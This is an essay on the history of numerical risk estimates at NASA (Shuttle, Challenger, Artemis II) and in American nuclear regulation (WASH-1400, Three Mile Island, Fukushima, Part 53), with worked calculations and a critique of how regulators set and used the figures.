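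In a 1985 safety analysis, staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote that the Shuttle programme had decided early on not to use reliability numbers in the design, and they gave two reasons. One was that verifying the numbers would take an impractical amount of testing. By the Jeffreys estimate used earlier for the water tank, engineers would indeed need about 500 booster firings without a failure to support a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The other reason was that standard failure rates were too pessimistic for hardware built to the quality requirements of crewed spaceflight. That may have been true, but NASA was not collecting the data needed to test it. For example, the Shuttle's components carried no indicators of how long they had run. George Rodney, NASA's safety chief after Challenger, said that such records were not hard to get but were expensive and a "big bookkeeping problem".

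NASA also had political reasons to be optimistic about risk. Apollo had ample money and support, but for the Shuttle NASA had to win over a sceptical President, Congress and budget office. In 1969, a NASA task group wanted the vehicle to be as safe as a commercial jet. By the first launch in 1981, NASA was assuring the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, said that some of his colleagues "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed the risk at whatever level they thought acceptable.

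### Three estimates for the Galileo launch

NASA still needed some numerical risk estimates because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter. Under a presidential directive, the President or the head of his science office had to review the safety of any launch of nuclear material before approving it. A panel from NASA and the Departments of Energy and Defense therefore needed the probability of an accident that would scatter the plutonium. IEEE Spectrum describes three of the resulting studies.

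The J. H. Wiggins Company published an early risk assessment of the space shuttle between 1979 and 1982. It identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest danger and reported that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically. The committee overseeing the contract instead "decided to assume" a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, reasoning that the historical record included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It also asked for a second case at 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made to qualify the boosters for carrying people.

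Some reduction was defensible because newer boosters may well have been better than older ones, but the committee offered no calculation to justify a factor of 17 to 29, let alone ten times that. The published total, a 1-in-1,000 to 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the Shuttle during launch, is also inconsistent with the assumption. If each of the two boosters fails once in 1,000 launches, the chance of losing the Shuttle is already about 1 in 500, without counting the engines or the fuel tank.

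Teledyne Energy Systems re-examined the data for the Air Force in 1983. Its analysts accused the earlier study of disregarding the launch record and assigning risk levels arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor direction". They estimated a booster failure rate of about 1 in 100 from that record. The Shuttle's own flights could not have justified a much lower figure. By January 1986 it had completed 24 flights, with 48 booster firings, without a booster failure. The Jeffreys estimate from those flights alone is also about 1 in 100 per booster.

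The Johnson Space Center produced the third study in 1985. Its staff assigned a probability level to each possible failure listed on their worksheets. They put a fracture of the booster's casing or joints at level 2, which a separate table described as "remote" and equated with 1 in 100,000. The number therefore came from a verbal category, without anyone counting anything or combining probabilities. It still looked like the other two estimates and served the same legal purpose.

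### What Challenger changed

On 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through the O-rings sealing a joint in Challenger's right booster. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. The Johnson Space Center had estimated the probability of this kind of failure at 1 in 100,000 the year before.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability. He found that working engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman wrote, in a passage Jones quotes, that NASA's management exaggerated the reliability of its product "to the point of fantasy".

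Some managers continued to defend the figure. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that 1 in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic". He put the actual risk at 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He was using a target as an estimate. When asked where the number came from, he cited engineering judgement, because NASA did not feel it had the statistical data. At 1 in 100,000 per launch, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000, compared with more than 1 in 5 at 1 in 100 per launch.

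The commission also learned that earlier O-ring damage had been worse in cold weather, and it repeatedly asked witnesses why nobody had analysed the relationship before the launch. NASA's policy of avoiding numerical risk estimates is part of the explanation, because managers who did not intend to calculate failure probabilities had less reason to ask for the data in a form that would have revealed the pattern.

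In January 1988, a National Research Council committee reviewed NASA's methods and found that the agency's analyses did not address how likely one hazard was compared with another, and so did not measure risk. NASA based every waiver of its safety requirements on FMEA alone. Its separate hazard analyses, which considered human error and the environment as well as hardware, did not inform those decisions. One official flow chart showed arrows leading into the box for hazard analysis but none leading from it to the approval of waivers. NASA had not updated some of these analyses for years, even after dangerous failures.

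The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the review, proposed an alternative. It distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing in one's own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from knowing how large the risk is. Analysts would express engineering confidence with the kind of curve Kaplan and Garrick use, drawn for the fraction of Shuttle launches that would end in a loss. Managers would have to show quantitatively that the evidence supported them before they dismissed a risk as "acceptable". Under that rule, the Johnson staff could not have entered "remote" for the booster joints without addressing the record of earlier boosters.

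The appendix overstates its case when it describes engineering confidence as objective and "not a matter of opinion", since it also counts expert judgement as part of the evidence and calls the statistical method "partly art". The 1 in 100,000 figure was an expert judgement too, but the proposed method would have let other people see what the judgement rested on and challenge it.

NASA redesigned the booster joint, created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, and began training engineers in PRA. But Rodney said that for every strong advocate of PRA at NASA, he could find ten people who thought it was oversold. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who was studying the agency at the time, suggested that proud engineers might take PRA as an insult because it implied their designs were not perfectly safe.

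The first widely quoted result of the new approach also came from Galileo. In December 1988, Planning Research Corporation estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of 2 (roughly 1 in 39 to 1 in 156). The estimate covered only the period from launch until the crew released the payload, so it left out re-entry, when Columbia broke up in 2003.

A risk of that size also mattered for the space station, which NASA intended to assemble with some two dozen Shuttle launches. At 1 in 78 per launch, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle along the way was about 27%. Jerry Grey of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics pointed out that the station had no spare modules. If NASA lost the one needed to keep the station in orbit, the station could fall to Earth before anyone built a replacement. He estimated that spares for the crucial modules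 would add about 10% to the cost, but he thought NASA was unwilling to ask Congress for the money.

By 1996, NASA was quoting a lower risk of 1 in 248. Bryan O'Connor, its director of Shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times that Science Applications International Corporation had produced this estimate after accounting for improvements to the boosters and the orbiter. O'Connor credited the same company with the earlier estimate of 1 in 78, but IEEE Spectrum, writing six months after the 1 in 78 study, credited Planning Research Corporation and is probably the better source.

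### Did the lack of a number cause the accident?

Jones argues that the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster was a dangerous design, and that the decision to launch in the cold was only the immediate cause. He writes that the Shuttle had no launch-abort or crew-escape system, used solid-fuel boosters that were less reliable than the alternatives, seated its crew beside the rockets instead of above them, and relied on fragile tiles to protect it from the heat of re-entry. In his view, NASA accepted this design because it had stopped calculating risk during Apollo. He thinks a risk calculation would have exposed the dangers while NASA could still avoid them.

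The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, had a different explanation. She found that managers had followed the safety rules, not broken them under pressure as she had expected. Engineers saw O-ring damage on one flight after another, reviewed it through the standard process, and classed it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, which Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance". The night before the launch, NASA's procedures required quantitative data to stop it, and the engineers worried about the cold had too little data to prove their case.

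The two accounts largely explain different things. Jones explains why a single leaking joint could kill the crew, and Vaughan explains why NASA kept flying with a joint it knew was leaking. But they imply different remedies. If Jones is right, the most useful reform is to calculate risk before settling a design. Vaughan puts more weight on how an organisation handles warnings once the system is operating.

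The Galileo studies count against the simplest version of Jones's claim. NASA's contractors had the booster record around the time of the first Shuttle flight, and Teledyne put the failure rate at about 1 in 100 nearly three years before the accident, but NASA did not accept that figure. Jones could reply that the design was already fixed by then. But an estimate made in the early 1970s would have faced the same budget and politics that shaped the design, and a committee willing to replace 1 in 59 with 1 in 1,000 might have done so then too. The first step of his argument also relies on the poorly documented Apollo story, although the 1985 document independently shows that the Shuttle's designers did not use reliability numbers.

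NASA had been using PRA for well over a decade by 2003, but the method alone did not prevent the loss of Columbia. Foam from the fuel tank had struck Shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as routine. On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam broke open the leading edge of the left wing, and the Shuttle disintegrated on its return. The accident board, to which Vaughan contributed, found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster. The manager of the Shuttle programme was still responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and the safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they oversaw. The board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for safety.

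NASA's use of numerical risk estimates became more formal in the same period. In its 2002 guide, the agency said it intended to use PRA in all its programmes, and in 2004 it issued requirements for how analysts should carry one out. It also kept FMEA. NASA stopped flying the Shuttle in 2011, after completing the space station, and reversed several of the choices that Jones criticises in its next crewed spacecraft, Orion. Orion's crew sits in a capsule above the rocket and has a launch escape system.

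### Limits for the Moon and no number for Artemis II

On 10 March 2026, shortly before Orion first carried a crew, on the Artemis II mission round the Moon, NASA's inspector general published a report on the landers for later missions. According to Spaceflight Now, the limit on the chance of losing the crew in the first two landings was 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. If the whole-mission limit includes the risk at the Moon, about 1 in 120 remains for the launch, the journeys out and back, and re-entry.

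NASA sets these risk thresholds in advance, and a separate calculation has to show whether a mission meets them. News reports confused these thresholds with estimates. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* presented the 1 in 30 threshold as the inspector general's estimate of the risk. The thresholds also applied to landings, and Artemis II was not going to land.

A threshold is useful only if analysts have enough evidence to check a design against it. The NASA inspector general's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports gaps in the planned tests and in the analyses of how crews might survive an accident. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the landers' uncrewed test flights do not have to carry life-support systems or airlocks, and SpaceX's does not have to carry the elevator that will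 lift astronauts 115 feet back to the cabin, which is their only way in. Analysts will therefore have to estimate the elevator's reliability on the Moon without having seen one operate there.

At the briefing on 12 March, reporters repeatedly pressed Lori Glaze and John Honeycutt for a numerical risk estimate for Artemis II, but they declined to give one. The first of Honeycutt's two main reasons was a lack of data. He said that new rockets had historically failed on about half of their first flights, and that a programme launching regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. Artemis II would be its rocket's second flight, but more than three years after the first, so he placed its risk somewhere between those two rates.

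His second reason was that he doubted the model. In NASA's calculations, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the greatest risk in human spaceflight, but he noted that the last two disasters had both started during the climb to orbit. "We can fool ourselves sometimes," he said. Burnett, in *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*, reports that he also warned against reducing the mission to a single probability. In a rough transcript that a reader posted below Zimmerman's *A day-by-day description of the entire Artemis-2 manned mission* (2026), he adds that working through hazards in detail puts a team in a better position than relying on probabilities. If the transcript is accurate, his view was close to Willoughby's.

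The figures in circulation that month were of several kinds:

| Figure | What it refers to | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | Losing the crew on an early Artemis landing mission | Threshold |
| 1 in 40 | Losing the crew during the lunar part of that mission | Threshold |
| 1 in 200 | Losing the crew on a 210-day commercial mission to the space station | Threshold |
| 1 in 125 | Losing Orion on its uncrewed flight in 2022 | Estimate made before the flight |
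| 1 in 70 | Losing the crew on a Shuttle flight | Approximate record (2 losses in 135 flights) |
| 1 in 2 | A new rocket failing on its first flight | Historical frequency |

Honeycutt's first reason is the weaker one, because PRA is meant for systems with little data, and NASA had published the 1 in 125 estimate when it had even less flight experience. Wattles points out in her report on the briefing that the agency had shared such figures during the Shuttle era and for many missions since.

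The second reason is more serious, because a model can rank debris first just by leaving out ways a launch might go wrong. But the two Shuttle accidents can't settle whether that happened with Orion, because its designers moved the crew away from the hazards that destroyed both Shuttles. Launch may actually account for a smaller share of Orion's risk. An outsider would need to see the calculation to decide between these explanations, which is an argument for publishing it along with its uncertainties.

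Refusing to give an estimate did not keep numbers out of the news. Honeycutt said that Artemis II was in "a much better position" than the 1-in-2 record of new rockets, but Scientific American's *NASA says teams are 'go' for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* put the chance of the mission going exactly to plan at just a little better than a coin toss. That figure was the chance that the rocket and mission would perform as intended, not the chance that the crew would survive. Orion has an escape system so that the crew can survive a rocket failure.

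The main technical objection concerned Orion's heat shield, which had come back from the 2022 flight with unexpected cracks and missing chunks. NASA investigated for more than a year, then decided to fly a nearly identical shield on a gentler path through the atmosphere. Wattles (2026) reports in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, called the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who served on the independent review of the problem, called it "a deviant heat shield" but believed that NASA understood it. NASA argued that changing how it made the shield would have introduced new uncertainties.

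In a statement carried by Behind the Black, Camarda complained that NASA relied on Monte Carlo simulations whose failure probabilities had proved wrong by orders of magnitude. He was not asking for a PRA. Pope, an outside expert, told Scientific American that the chance of a heat-shield failure was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. This was a personal judgement, but even its lower end is more than twice the 1 in 125 that NASA had given for losing the whole capsule. NASA had made its estimate before anyone saw the damage, so it could not simply have repeated that figure in 2026.

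Honeycutt said that the launch review had included quiet time for dissent and that nobody dissented. Vaughan's work gives a reason not to take much comfort from that, since the O-rings had also passed through the approved process. But NASA did treat the heat shield differently. It delayed the mission to find the cause, changed the flight path, and asked outsiders to check its reasoning. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) reports that Paul Hill, who led the outsiders, expected to reject the explanation before the evidence persuaded him.

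Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned its crew safely. NASA does not appear to have published a risk estimate for the mission since. The safe return is weak evidence of who was right about the risk, because even a heat shield with a 1-in-5 chance of failing would survive four flights in five. The shield's condition is better evidence, since NASA had predicted that the new re-entry path would make it safe. In June, Outlook India's *NASA Announces Its Artemis III Crew Which Will Test Important Equipment* (2026) reported that the shield appeared to have come through better than the Artemis I shield, although NASA had not yet released its final report. By then the agency had added another crewed flight in Earth orbit before the first landing, partly to collect more data on the heat shield.

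## Why did nuclear regulators first distrust reactor risk numbers and later rely on them?

American nuclear regulators published a risk estimate for reactors in 1975, withdrew their support for it in 1979, and later made the method behind it part of their rules. They had rarely used such estimates before the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, required designers to plan for a set of design-basis accidents. Its technical staff doubted that anyone could calculate the probability of a worse accident.

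### The search for a reassuring number

Early doubts about reactor risk numbers came from experience. In 1953, the statistics director at the Hanford weapons reactors, which General Electric ran for the government, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead to it. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and the reactors (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history written for the NRC).

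In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study of the worst accident that could happen at a large civilian reactor. It estimated that the accident could kill 3,400 people, but the AEC had not calculated its probability. Some experts refused even to guess, because a guess would suggest that the probability could be known. A 1965 update assumed larger reactors and predicted worse consequences. The AEC then hired a contractor to calculate probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognized that the figures were useless, partly because nobody could estimate common-cause failures, and it did not publish the update.

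In 1970, Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see the update. The AEC refused to release it and promised a new study. Officially, the new study would help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that some AEC officials also wanted to compare meltdowns with other catastrophes to prove that reactors were safe.

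### What the Reactor Safety Study calculated

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work from 1972. It took 60 people three years. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory duties in January 1975 and published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its document number.

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. The analysts used event trees and fault trees to study thousands of possible accidents that began with events such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. They then matched the possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

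| Outcome | Calculated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more people die soon afterwards | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more die soon afterwards | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more die soon afterwards | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 die soon afterwards (the largest value reported) | about 1 in a billion |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that meltdowns were more likely than many specialists had expected, but usually much less harmful. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst case was almost as deadly as the one estimated in 1957, though for much larger reactors. The main new element was an estimate of how likely that worst case was.

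That probability depended heavily on the model. American commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. The Jeffreys estimate used earlier for the water tank, applied to that record alone, gives a mean rate of 1 meltdown per 400 reactor-years. Support for a figure 50 times lower had to come from the fault trees and event trees.

The executive summary compared reactor risks with more familiar ones. It put the chance that any of 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, the same as for a meteor striking an American city. It put the chance that someone living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The summary left it to society to decide whether the risk was acceptable, but the comparisons strongly suggested that it was.

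The charts behind these comparisons included only deaths soon after an accident because, according to a footnote, no comparable data on later deaths existed for other hazards. For a reactor accident with a probability of 1 in a million per year, another table listed 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That adds up to several thousand potentially fatal cancers, while the charts would show fewer than ten deaths for the same accident.

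### What the Lewis group found

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that held hearings on the study, complained in 1977 that it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that fault trees and event trees, combined with adequate data, were the best available tools for estimating accident probabilities, and it credited Rasmussen's team with making the study of reactor safety more rational. But it could not tell whether the team's calculated probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed that their error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were often too thin, analysts could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. The group also criticised the treatment of earthquakes, fires,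 human error and evacuation.

The executive summary had given the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. For 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 40 to 1,000 years. If the true factor were 20, the range would be one every 10 to 4,000 years, which is too uncertain to support a comparison with meteors.

Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was not a summary of the report. He thought it was meant to tell the public that reactors were safe compared with other risks. The group also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms of the draft, and that the report was so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

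The NRC accepted these findings. On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement and a set of instructions to the staff. Together they treated the parts of the study differently:

| Part of the study | The NRC's position from January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | It withdrew any past endorsement |
| Overall risk of a reactor accident | It did not regard the figure as reliable |
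| Probabilities of particular events | Staff could use them to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis of a decision |
| Model of harm outside the plant | Staff could not base the licensing of a site on it until others had refined and tested it |
| PRA as a method | It supported wider use in regulation, where the data were good enough |

The NRC still wanted PRA for ranking risks, but it would not rely on this study's absolute numbers. Its instructions also warned staff that it was difficult to place high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was well below the 1 in 400 set by experience.

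Newspapers reported a retreat, and one senior official later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". But a staff survey from December 1978, which an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent to a licensing appeal board, found only three uses of the study that needed reconsidering. In one, staff had used the probability of a meltdown as a benchmark for a safety target.

### What Three Mile Island confirmed

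Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The pumps that normally fed water to its steam generators stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps the reactor needed.

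Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the classic design-basis accident. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than people had thought. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operator errors. The team had also predicted that the containment building would limit the harm from most meltdowns, and little radioactivity escaped in the accident. Official inquiries afterward called for more use of risk assessment.

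But the analysts had foreseen only the type of accident, not this particular one. Bartel points out that they had studied a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and that their model had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed.

One accident also could not show whether the estimated frequency was right. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%, so either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low. The worldwide record of core damage is a better test because it covers many more reactor-years.

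Robert Budnitz, who served in the Lewis group and then ran the NRC's research office, judged the study more favourably in 2015. He said that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He knew the work well, but he had also helped lead the programme that developed it further.

### How the NRC came to rely on PRA

The NRC funded research on earthquakes, fires and human error, which filled many of the gaps that the Lewis group had identified. Wellock thinks PRA also benefited once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safer than everything else, because analysts could then use it to make reactors safer. The industry adopted PRA in the hope of avoiding new rules. It began a large programme of severe-accident studies in 1981 and concluded in 1984 that the risks were even lower than earlier studies had found.

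In 1986, the NRC set safety goals for reactors that included two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes.

Figures in the Reactor Safety Study show roughly how small 0.1% of these risks is. The study put the average American's risk of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600 per year, so 0.1% of that is 1 in 1.6 million a year. It expected 17,000 cancers a year in a population of 10 million, so 0.1% of that rate is 1.7 in a million per person a year. The NRC uses slightly different rounded values, 1 in 2 million for accidental death and 2 in a million for cancer.

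Nobody can check such objectives by counting deaths. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, argued on behalf of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, that the added cancer risk would be undetectable within the ordinary variation in cancer rates. Analysts can still compare a calculated risk with the objectives, even though an inspector couldn't measure whether a working plant meets them. For everyday use, the NRC adopted substitutes that are easier to calculate: frequencies of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases of radioactivity.

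NUREG-1150, the successor to Rasmussen's study, appeared in December 1990. It covered five plants, used formal expert elicitation where data were poor, and reported its results as distributions. For accidents that began with faults inside the plant, the mean core damage frequency ranged from about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 340 in a million at Zion in Illinois. Much of Zion's risk came from a single cooling-water system, because losing it could both start a leak and disable the pumps meant to replace the lost water.

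The spread was too wide for two plants to represent 100. In 1988, while that work was under way, the NRC had asked every owner to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Owners responded with PRAs, and the NRC later extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other external hazards. These examinations gave the NRC and the owners plant-specific models they could use in later decisions.

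In 1995, the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more in all regulatory matters "to the extent supported by the state of the art". Three years later it issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a plant owner can use PRA to justify a change to its licence.

### A plant change under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The guide sorts proposed changes by how much they would add to the core damage frequency:

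- An increase below 1 in a million per year is very small, and the NRC will normally consider it.
- For an increase between 1 and 10 in a million, the owner must also show that the plant's total is below 100 in a million.
- The NRC will not normally consider an increase above 10 in a million.

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The change must also be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, as under the NRC's fire-protection rules. It must comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption, and the owner must monitor its effects.

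Suppose the cooling plant from the earlier calculation were a reactor, and its owner wanted to test the two emergency pumps less often to save money. A pump that breaks while idle stays broken until the next test. If all pump failures happen this way, doubling the time between tests roughly doubles the chance that a pump fails when needed. As before, a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the plant needs the pumps 0.1 times a year, and the operator fails to restore cooling 1 time in 10.

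| Time between tests | Failure probability of each pump | Core damage from pump failures, per million years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.010 | 10.8 | – |
| Half as long again | 0.015 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Twice as long | 0.020 | 23.2 | 12.4 |

Doubling the interval would add 12.4 in a million, which is more than the NRC will normally consider. Extending it by half would add 6.0, so the decision would depend on the plant's other risks. If all other accidents, including those caused by fires and earthquakes, contribute 50 in a million, the new total is about 67 and the change may go forward. If they contribute 90, the total is about 107 and the change would fail.

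The owner must also check the limits on large early releases. If 1 in 20 core-damage accidents leads to such a release, the change raises the frequency of these releases by 0.3 in a million, to about 3.3 in a million. The guide allows an increase of that size if the total stays below 10 in a million.

The NRC's reviewers would then test the assumptions. If a fifth of pump failures had a shared cause instead of a tenth, the longer interval would add 10.8 in a million instead of 6.0, and the proposal would exceed the limit, so the owner would need good evidence about shared causes. Reviewers would also consider defence in depth, asking whether the plant now relied too much on the operator's last chance to restore cooling. If they approved the change, the owner would have to track pump failures and shorten the interval again if failures increased.

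The 6.0 and the total of 67 would settle the matter under risk-based regulation, but under the risk-informed approach they only allow the owner to make a case. The guide also warns against treating its limits as exact, so 10.1 isn't an automatic fail, nor is 9.9 an automatic pass. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) endorsed a separate industry procedure for evaluating changes at newer kinds of reactor whose owners prepared their licences using particular industry methods.

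### Fukushima had the numbers

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Emergency power worked after the earthquake until the water disabled it, and three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident, a complete loss of alternating-current power, as an important risk in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. However, a PRA of a reactor in Virginia could not show how high the sea might rise at Fukushima.

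The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated that height several times. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres.

| Year | Basis of TEPCO's estimate | Highest water level |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Standard method of Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | A large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
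| 2008 | A repeat of a tsunami from the year 869 | about 9 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 15 m |

In a 2006 conference paper, TEPCO's engineers had also estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, a tsunami had about a 10% chance of exceeding the plant's defences within 50 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. A wave just over 6 metres would have threatened the seawater pumps without reaching the reactor buildings. Even so, to meet the American guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, the plant's staff would have had to prevent core damage in at least 19 out of 20 such floods.

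TEPCO did not change the plant in response to these results because no rule in Japan required it to. The 15.7-metre estimate relied on a government panel's 2002 forecast that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima, and TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast. In July 2008, they asked Japan's society of civil engineers to study the question and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO told the regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

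Japanese courts later disagreed about whether the managers should have acted. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and in June an appeal court overturned the 2022 ruling. The cases depended largely on whether the forecast had been reliable enough to require expensive changes. It was reasonable to wait for better evidence about the forecast, but not to leave emergency power where a flood could reach it, because watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have helped whichever estimate was right.

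Japan replaced its regulator in 2012. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority required owners to protect each plant against a newly calculated "standard tsunami" and to prepare for accidents that exceeded the design basis. It also set a goal that accidents releasing a large amount of radioactive caesium should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The stricter design rules had the most immediate effect, because a plant had to meet them before it could restart.

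The NRC also turned first to defence in depth. In 2012, it ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators that could keep the fuel cool after an extreme event, whatever its calculated probability. It also told owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards. In 2019, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove from a permanent rule a general requirement that this equipment withstand the recalculated hazards. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

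### A new rule without a required number

Part 53, an American attempt to build reactor regulation around risk, took effect on 29 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026), applicants can still choose the older licensing rules in Parts 50 and 52 instead. Congress had told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor, because the existing ones had developed around water-cooled designs.

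Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that PRA mostly supplements fixed requirements in the older rules, whereas under Part 53 it helps determine which equipment matters most for safety and how owners plan for emergencies and security. Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion. The NRC argues on its *Part 53* page that this criterion ignored how much a component mattered to risk. An applicant could therefore try to show that one highly reliable component is enough where the older rules would require a second.

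Yet an applicant may be able to avoid a full PRA. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* calls for a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two, and the owner must update the analysis at least every five years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had asked for this flexibility, citing a 2024 law that directed the NRC towards alternatives to PRA. The same clause still requires applicants to analyse design-basis accidents by traditional, non-probabilistic methods.

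Part 53 sets no numerical risk limit for the wider set of accidents. An early draft would have written the 0.1% health objectives into the rule, which Stein had opposed. The final text, in eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, instead has applicants propose measures of the plant's overall risk, and targets for them, that are "acceptable" to the NRC.

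Supporters expect Part 53 to remove a mismatch between new designs and old rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls that mismatch a persistent source of delay and uncertainty. NRC officials hope to review applications in 18 months or less and perhaps halve their cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

Commenters objected for different reasons, as the NRC's (2026) published replies to public comments show. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, complained that a radiation dose without a stated frequency can't establish a risk, and that the lack of firm criteria exposed applicants to arbitrary decisions. Romney Duffey thought the rule's frequency categories were arbitrary because nobody could verify such low frequencies from experience. Tom Gurdziel wanted a panel of experts to judge each new type of reactor until it had run for five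 to seven years.

The NRC told Keller that applicants must define their own criteria for each category of accident, and told Gurdziel that early discussions and later inspections could deal with unfamiliar designs. It also said no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". This position is consistent with risk-informed regulation, but it doesn't fully answer Keller's complaint. When the applicant proposes the target and the NRC decides whether it is acceptable, how strict the rule is depends on who reviews the proposal.

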